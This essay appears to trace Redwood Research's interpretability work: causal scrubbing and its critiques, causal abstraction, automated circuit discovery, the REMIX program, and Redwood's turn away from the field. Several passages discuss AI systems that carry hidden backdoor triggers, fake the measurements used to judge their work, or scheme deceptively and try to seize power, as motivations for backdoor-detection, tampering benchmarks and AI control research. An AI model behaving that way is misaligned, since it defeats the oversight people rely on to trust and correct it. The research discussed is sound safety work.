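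An incomplete hypothesis can also score too well if it omits a part of the model that hurts performance on the task. Suppose a researcher explains how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" but leaves out the negative name movers. Scrubbing then feeds those heads unrelated prompts, so they stop suppressing "Mary" and the score goes up. This gain can cancel the loss from another omitted part, making the hypothesis look complete.

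In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, researchers outside Redwood tested the method on small programs whose workings they knew. The method often did well. For a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, they tried all 24 possible orders as hypotheses, and the scrubbed loss rose as the hypothesized order got further from the true order.

But they also built false hypotheses that scored 100%. In one example, a program adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2, so its average error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. Scrubbing swaps that number at random, which has no effect half the time, reduces the error to 0 a quarter of the time and raises it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis still scores 100%. Checking the error on each input separately would have shown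 that it was false.

Redwood suggested addressing such problems by letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever that would change the score most. In a reply to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Shlegeris regretted having called the method a test of hypotheses and said he now preferred to describe it as a way to work out one strong prediction that a hypothesis makes. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis has a problem, but many false hypotheses make some true predictions.

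Causal scrubbing also has practical limits. The algorithm swaps two inputs only if they agree exactly on a feature, which is awkward for features that vary continuously. The dataset may contain no suitable partner for a given input. The algorithm also handles each path through the interpretation graph separately, so its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Redwood Research needed up to 51 separate inputs per run to test the full parenthesis hypothesis on a model with six heads.

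### What does 50% mean?

A few months after the work, Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores. He recalled "numbers like 20% and 50%" for induction and the parenthesis checker, and wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 50% might mean that an explanation is basically wrong, or that it is mostly right but lacks some minor details. The published figures are higher, at 35% for the standard account of induction and 72% for the most detailed account of the parenthesis checker, but the same difficulty applies to them.

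He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%. If the score was much lower, he wanted to see whether the explanation was useful for tasks such as finding inputs that fool the model or telling apart two mechanisms that produce the same output. Researchers could still use causal scrubbing to search for explanations, much as developers train language models to predict text and then judge them by other abilities.

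Neel Nanda liked the idea of describing an explanation by the inputs it treats as equivalent, but worried that the method "sets the bar too high" for what counts as a real circuit. Some of the results above support his concern. For example, the standard account of induction scored only 35%, even though it correctly describes how the heads find a repeated token.

Chan pointed out that some explanations do pass the test. He had written his own version of it for small networks trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, and the published explanation held up quite well. Two other researchers used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a pair of interpretability puzzles set by Stephen Casper. But these are toy models that each do one narrow task, and Shlegeris doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a larger model.

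In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the metric the most reasonable one available "by a pretty large margin". Few researchers had adopted it, which he suspected was partly because it was a nuisance to implement and partly because it made their explanations look bad (rightly, in his view). Redwood stopped working on interpretability partly because of the low scores.

### Causal abstraction

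A group at Stanford had been developing a similar test since 2020. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete account of it. Like causal scrubbing, the test starts with a model, a simpler graph and a correspondence between the two, but researchers then make the same change to both and check whether the results match.

In the toy example, the answer for the input (1, 2, 9) is "no". Suppose we replace A's activation on this input with its activation on (8, 0, 4), where the first number is above 3. The same replacement in the interpretation graph changes the graph's answer to "yes", so the model's answer should also change to "yes". Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because it makes only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. As Geiger and colleagues observe, it uses the interpretation graph only to choose inputs and never intervenes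 on the graph itself.

This lets a hypothesis that explains nothing get a perfect score in causal scrubbing. A researcher could propose that every node matters and preserves all the information it receives, which permits no swaps that could change anything. Causal abstraction would reject that hypothesis. But causal scrubbing can give each path through the model a separate input, creating combinations of activations that causal abstraction never tries. Each method therefore accepts some explanations that the other rejects.

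Both methods need someone to supply the explanation. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, because researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may never find the actual structure.

### Automating the search

Causal scrubbing inspired an attempt to automate part of that work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) introduced the ACDC algorithm. According to Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Conmy and colleagues did much of the research during Redwood's REMIX program.

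ACDC starts with the full graph of connections between a model's components and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it patches in an activation from a different input. If the model's output barely changes, ACDC deletes the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit.

The team tried ACDC on a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with a year later than the first. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand, and it recovered all five component types in the known circuit. It did less well on indirect object identification. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says ACDC rediscovered that whole circuit, but Conmy and colleagues reported that it tends to miss the negative name movers.

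Testing connections one by one is slow. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy replaced the individual experiments with an estimate based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation. Their method scores every connection at once, using two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass. It found known circuits more accurately than ACDC did. Neither method produces an interpretation graph, so a person still has to work out what information each connection carries before causal scrubbing can test that explanation.

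## REMIX and Redwood's decision to leave the field

In October 2022, Redwood announced the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), which invited outsiders to help it produce more explanations like the indirect object circuit. Redwood planned to bring 30 to 50 people to Berkeley for at least a month each, mostly in December and January. Applicants needed some Python and linear algebra but no background in interpretability, and Redwood would pay for their travel, housing and time. Within a few months, Redwood's leaders had largely given up on this kind of interpretability research.

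### The program

REMIX began with a week of training, in which participants worked in pairs to replicate Redwood's results. The schedule covered causal scrubbing on Wednesday, the parenthesis checker on Thursday and the indirect object circuit on Friday. Participants would then split into small groups to study new behaviours, probably in GPT-2 small, under the direction of Redwood's staff.

Causal scrubbing made running so many projects in parallel look feasible. Before it, reviewers had to study each explanation in depth to judge it, so Redwood expected a large batch of explanations from newcomers to be unreliable. REMIX participants had to run causal scrubbing on any serious result before submitting it for internal review, which Redwood expected would save reviewers a lot of work.

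Redwood hoped to learn whether different models perform the same task in similar ways, and whether studying new behaviours would reveal surprises like the position pointer in the indirect object circuit. It also wanted to find people to hire, and to practise running a large joint project in case safety research ever needed one. Shlegeris thought the research alone would probably make REMIX worthwhile, but he admitted that it was an odd way to do science and that the decision to run it rested partly on the value of training people.

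It is hard to say how much REMIX achieved, because Redwood Research's page about the program gives no attendance figure or list of results. The best-known work connected with it is ACDC, the automatic circuit-finding algorithm, since Conmy and colleagues did much of that research during the program. Nanda had hoped to see at REMIX whether causal scrubbing could help people find circuits as well as check them. A reply to him under Redwood Research's post described a simple method, similar to the search ACDC automates: resample each component, keep the ones whose replacement does the most harm, then repeat the search among the components that feed into those.

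Redwood also shared its REMIX materials and causal scrubbing code with outside researchers, which helped them write *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of the more careful criticisms of Redwood's method.

### When the doubts began

Shlegeris and Greenblatt remember the timing differently. Shlegeris dates his change of mind to a week's holiday in the middle of the program, around December 2022. He walked around alone in the classroom where he had been giving talks, asking himself whether mechanistic interpretability made sense and deserved so much of Redwood's effort. Greenblatt, who was away that week, recalls that they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX started.

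Their writing at the time gives some support to both. In the October announcement, Shlegeris warned that Redwood was doing streetlight interpretability, but he still found new examples useful and thought the returns might fall off after about ten more projects. The same announcement called mechanistic interpretability one of the most promising ways to help prevent an AI takeover. Around November, the team began to see from causal scrubbing experiments that its explanations were substantially incomplete. It therefore had serious doubts before most of REMIX, but probably decided to act on them during the program or soon after it.

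### How small models choose between "is" and "was"

The scrubbing scores shook Redwood's researchers because they had believed that the field understood some of these behaviours well. Greenblatt felt that the existing literature had misled them, though he acknowledged that they might have read it too uncritically. His own research also suggested that the field understood less than they had thought. Most of that research is unpublished, and its clearest result concerns how small language models predict whether the next word is "is" or "was".

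Greenblatt didn't pick this behaviour because it looked easy. He picked it because it accounts for a relatively large part of a small model's loss, and because anything that helps predict the tense could play a role. He worked on models with two to four layers and rewrote each one as a sum of terms, which he grouped by how many words they depend on. In simplified form, with a positive score favouring "was":

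$$\text{score} = \sum_i a(w_i) + \sum_{i<j} b(w_i, w_j) + \dots$$

For example, a first-order term might make "was" more likely whenever "1990" appears. But a person born in 1990 may well be alive, so a second-order term might cancel part of that effect when "born" also appears. Third-order terms depend on three words, and so on.

He then read a lot of web text and tried to work out what each group of terms did, and which ones he could simplify or drop. He found a very large number of heuristics. Some depended on capital letters, some subtracted from others, and the MLPs added further adjustments. He saw no short way to write all this down, and no way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another machine learning model.

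The study has obvious weaknesses as evidence. Since Greenblatt didn't publish it, nobody outside Redwood can check how much of the mess came from the models and how much from his method. Higher-order terms took so much compute that the team spent much of its effort on infrastructure, and the method worked best on custom models whose architecture made the calculations easier. Greenblatt now doubts that he was working at the right level of abstraction. He also cautions that the result may not fully carry over to large models, though he suspects that they are mostly no easier.

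Still, the study suggests a way circuit research can go wrong. A researcher changes one mechanism, sees the output change and concludes that this is how the model does the task, when the experiment shows only that the mechanism plays a part. Many smaller mechanisms may together matter more, and a researcher who looks only for tidy ones won't notice them.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt also suggest why networks might be like this. Biologists can treat a protein as a unit because its parts are stuck together, and so interact with each other far more than with anything else in the cell. Nothing comparable holds a neural network's activations together. There may be no good unit larger than the basic mathematical operations, in which case every higher-level description will lose a lot of detail. This is a conjecture, and the heads in the indirect object circuit are some evidence against a strong version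 of it, since many of them perform recognisable functions.

### Looking for a use

Redwood's researchers also asked how they would use good explanations if they had them. They listed problems that seemed impossible to solve without looking inside a model, and imagined the first project they would run on each. Usually that project didn't involve a detailed, human-readable explanation, because there was an easier approach.

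Greenblatt thinks later work supports this. In auditing games, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. Researchers at Anthropic have used interpretability in such games, but as Greenblatt describes it, they mostly needed to notice that an individual feature was active. He suspects that quite weak tools would have been enough. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay that circulated among safety researchers, argues more generally that almost anything people want to do with interpretability is easier without it, and guesses that this is why Redwood stopped.

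In the first half of 2023 Redwood kept working with model internals but dropped the requirement to explain them. It looked for problems where access to a model's activations should give an advantage over watching its behaviour, and it compared every method with the simplest alternative. The results were not kind to complicated methods:

- **Backdoor detection.** The team tried to catch a model in the act of responding to a hidden trigger. It began with elaborate methods, some of them related to causal scrubbing, and was slow to discover that simple baselines did better.
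- **Measurement tampering.** Here an AI system fakes the measurements that people use to judge its work. Redwood built a benchmark for detecting this, expecting to learn something by refining its methods, but very simple ones worked best.

Shlegeris considers this a step in the right direction, though he thinks the settings they chose were too strange and abstract. Later in 2023 Redwood moved on to AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are trying to.

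### The argument with Nanda

In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 1 December 2023), Greenblatt and Shlegeris put their case to Neel Nanda, who was about to supervise a new group of interpretability researchers. The participants agreed that the field had not yet produced anything useful outside interpretability itself, but disagreed about how much that mattered and how good an explanation has to be.

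Shlegeris denied that induction heads exist, if the name means heads that induction explains well. He guessed that induction might explain less than 1% of what these heads do. Nanda thought this was crazily low and asked how much of the damage from mean-ablating the heads would be repaired by replacing them with a short program that does strict induction. Shlegeris guessed 10–20%, and Greenblatt agreed.

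Nanda had never claimed that these heads do only induction. His point was that researchers can read an induction algorithm off some heads' weights, and can find heads that behave this way in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A model that was a mess all the way down would have no such heads. (This also counts against the gloomiest reading of the "is"/"was" study, though a model can easily contain some clean mechanisms and a great many messy ones.)

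His best example of a well-explained component was head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers in the indirect object circuit. Researchers he supervised had studied it on ordinary text, where it mostly stops the model from repeating earlier words too readily. This account recovered 77% of the head's effect on the loss, but a more specific version recovered only 30–40%. Shlegeris replied that 30–40% was not a complete explanation, and that safety might require "many nines of reliability".

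Greenblatt put the threshold at about 99%, for much the same reason that Chan distrusted percentages. He roughly estimated that GPT-3.5 would score 98% on a scale where simple word statistics score 0% and GPT-4 scores 100%. An explanation of GPT-4 that recovered 90% might therefore cover only abilities that weaker and safer models share.

Nanda called this a compelling point and later said it was the part of the discussion he found most interesting. He had two answers. First, he doubted that GPT-4 was slightly better at everything and thought it got a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 got wrong, so researchers might learn what they needed by studying those. Second, any ablation puts the model into a somewhat unnatural state, and this may cause some of the lost performance, rather than a bad explanation. Shlegeris asked why he was so sure that the ablation was at fault. Greenblatt was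 open to retraining the rest of the model to work with the explanation and then measuring what was still missing, as a possible way around the problem.

Shlegeris also proposed a test of Nanda's first answer. Researchers would choose a task that a large model does far better than a small one and explain how the large model does it. They would then add that explanation to the small model and see whether it closes 80% of the gap. This avoids the problem with percentages, because the small model's existing abilities don't count towards the score. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expected any attempt to fail, and Nanda wasn't very hopeful either.

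They spent less time on deception, though it was the reason Redwood had entered the field. Greenblatt argued that any part of a model that researchers left unexplained could contain the scheming. Even if they translated the whole model into a readable program, it might be so large that nobody could rule out a dangerous interaction between its pieces. He therefore doubted that interpretability would ever lower his odds that a model was deceptive by more than a factor of ten. Catching a deceptive model could be much easier, because researchers would need to find only one input that makes it try to seize power.

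### Does an explanation have to be nearly complete?

The dialogue ended without agreement, and several readers rejected the 99% standard in the comments. Rohin Shah agreed that current methods fall far short of it unless the "circuit" includes a large fraction of the model, but he wasn't convinced that useful applications require meeting it. Arthur Conmy pointed out that if researchers explain a narrow task, the model's performance on all other text is irrelevant. Greenblatt accepted this for tasks where GPT-3.5 does far worse than GPT-4, but expected such tasks to be harder to explain.

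Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, gave the most detailed reply. The obvious way to find out whether a model believes a statement is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, on statements labelled true or false. But the model may represent "this is true" and "humans believe this" separately, and if the two agree on every statement that people can label, the probe might learn either one. Researchers with even a rough understanding of the model could look at where each signal comes from, and distrust one that depends on reasoning about people.

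Marks also had a precedent in work on an image model that classified birds partly by irrelevant features of the pictures. Researchers formed a general idea of what some of its attention heads respond to and switched off the ones that seemed to track irrelevant features. This improved the classifier without collecting better labels, even though the researchers had explained far less than 99% of the model.

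Greenblatt thought this would be harder for truth, because researchers might find 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth and have no clear way to choose among them. He guessed that the bird task was easy enough that the model could still do it without those heads, and that a simpler method would have worked just as well, but he wasn't sure. The bird example does show that a rough explanation can be useful. Redwood's narrower objection is that a rough explanation still has to beat the simpler method in a direct comparison.

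### Later verdicts

Some time after the dialogue, Shlegeris reviewed causal scrubbing in the comments on Redwood Research's post. He called the work "a solid intellectual contribution", mainly because it had produced negative results about interpretability. He was glad that these results had persuaded Redwood to stop, but he wished Redwood had never tried to produce faithful explanations, or researched interpretability at all. He no longer cared much about measuring faithfulness, since he thought faithful explanations of realistic models were unattainable. He advised people who work with model internals to judge their methods by performance on practical tasks, such as detecting measurement tampering.

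He was a little more generous in the podcast that Shlegeris and Greenblatt recorded in 2025. He still thought that Redwood should have skipped interpretability and spent the time working out how AI development was likely to go and what a safety plan would need. But he now believed that interpretability research was worth doing for reasons other than the original one. He also thought the indirect object paper had helped the field, if only by showing that things don't work out as neatly as people would like. (The podcast transcript calls the paper's first author Rowan Wang, while the paper has Kevin Wang.)

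Much of their criticism in the podcast is of Redwood rather than the field. Shlegeris regrets giving so much weight to his talent for inventing mathematical concepts, which turned out not to be the most important skill. If they were going to study networks at all, he says, they should have behaved like biologists with the first microscope, looking at many things quickly and reporting whatever was interesting. Greenblatt thinks they were not yet very good researchers and had poor instincts about when to give up on an idea. A more experienced team might have got further with the same methods, so Redwood's failure is weaker evidence against interpretability than their conclusion alone would suggest.

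Greenblatt also wonders whether Redwood has "overcorrected" and now does too little research that would matter enormously if it worked. One of his own ambitious ideas is close to interpretability. Future models may reason in vectors that people can't read instead of in words, and he would like someone to train a decoder that translates those vectors into language without analyzing the model's circuits.

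Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who helped develop causal abstraction, thinks interpretability researchers are too hard on themselves. In *Methodological disaster zone*, his commentary on a song that mocks the field's methods, he writes that they do more hand-wringing over methods and minor setbacks than anyone else in AI. He attributes this to the field still working out its goals, and he denies that it is in worse shape than other areas. He may well be right, but Redwood's complaint was that it needed explanations good enough to rule out deception and didn't think it would get them.

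Nanda has since moved some way towards Redwood's position. In December 2025 he and his team at Google DeepMind set out a "pragmatic" approach to interpretability, in which they give up on fully reverse-engineering models and measure progress on concrete problems. In a late comment under the dialogue with Greenblatt and colleagues, he defended judging research ideas by whether they let people do anything new. A reader had objected that this would draw researchers towards whatever is easiest to measure, and wanted them to aim to learn true things about models instead.
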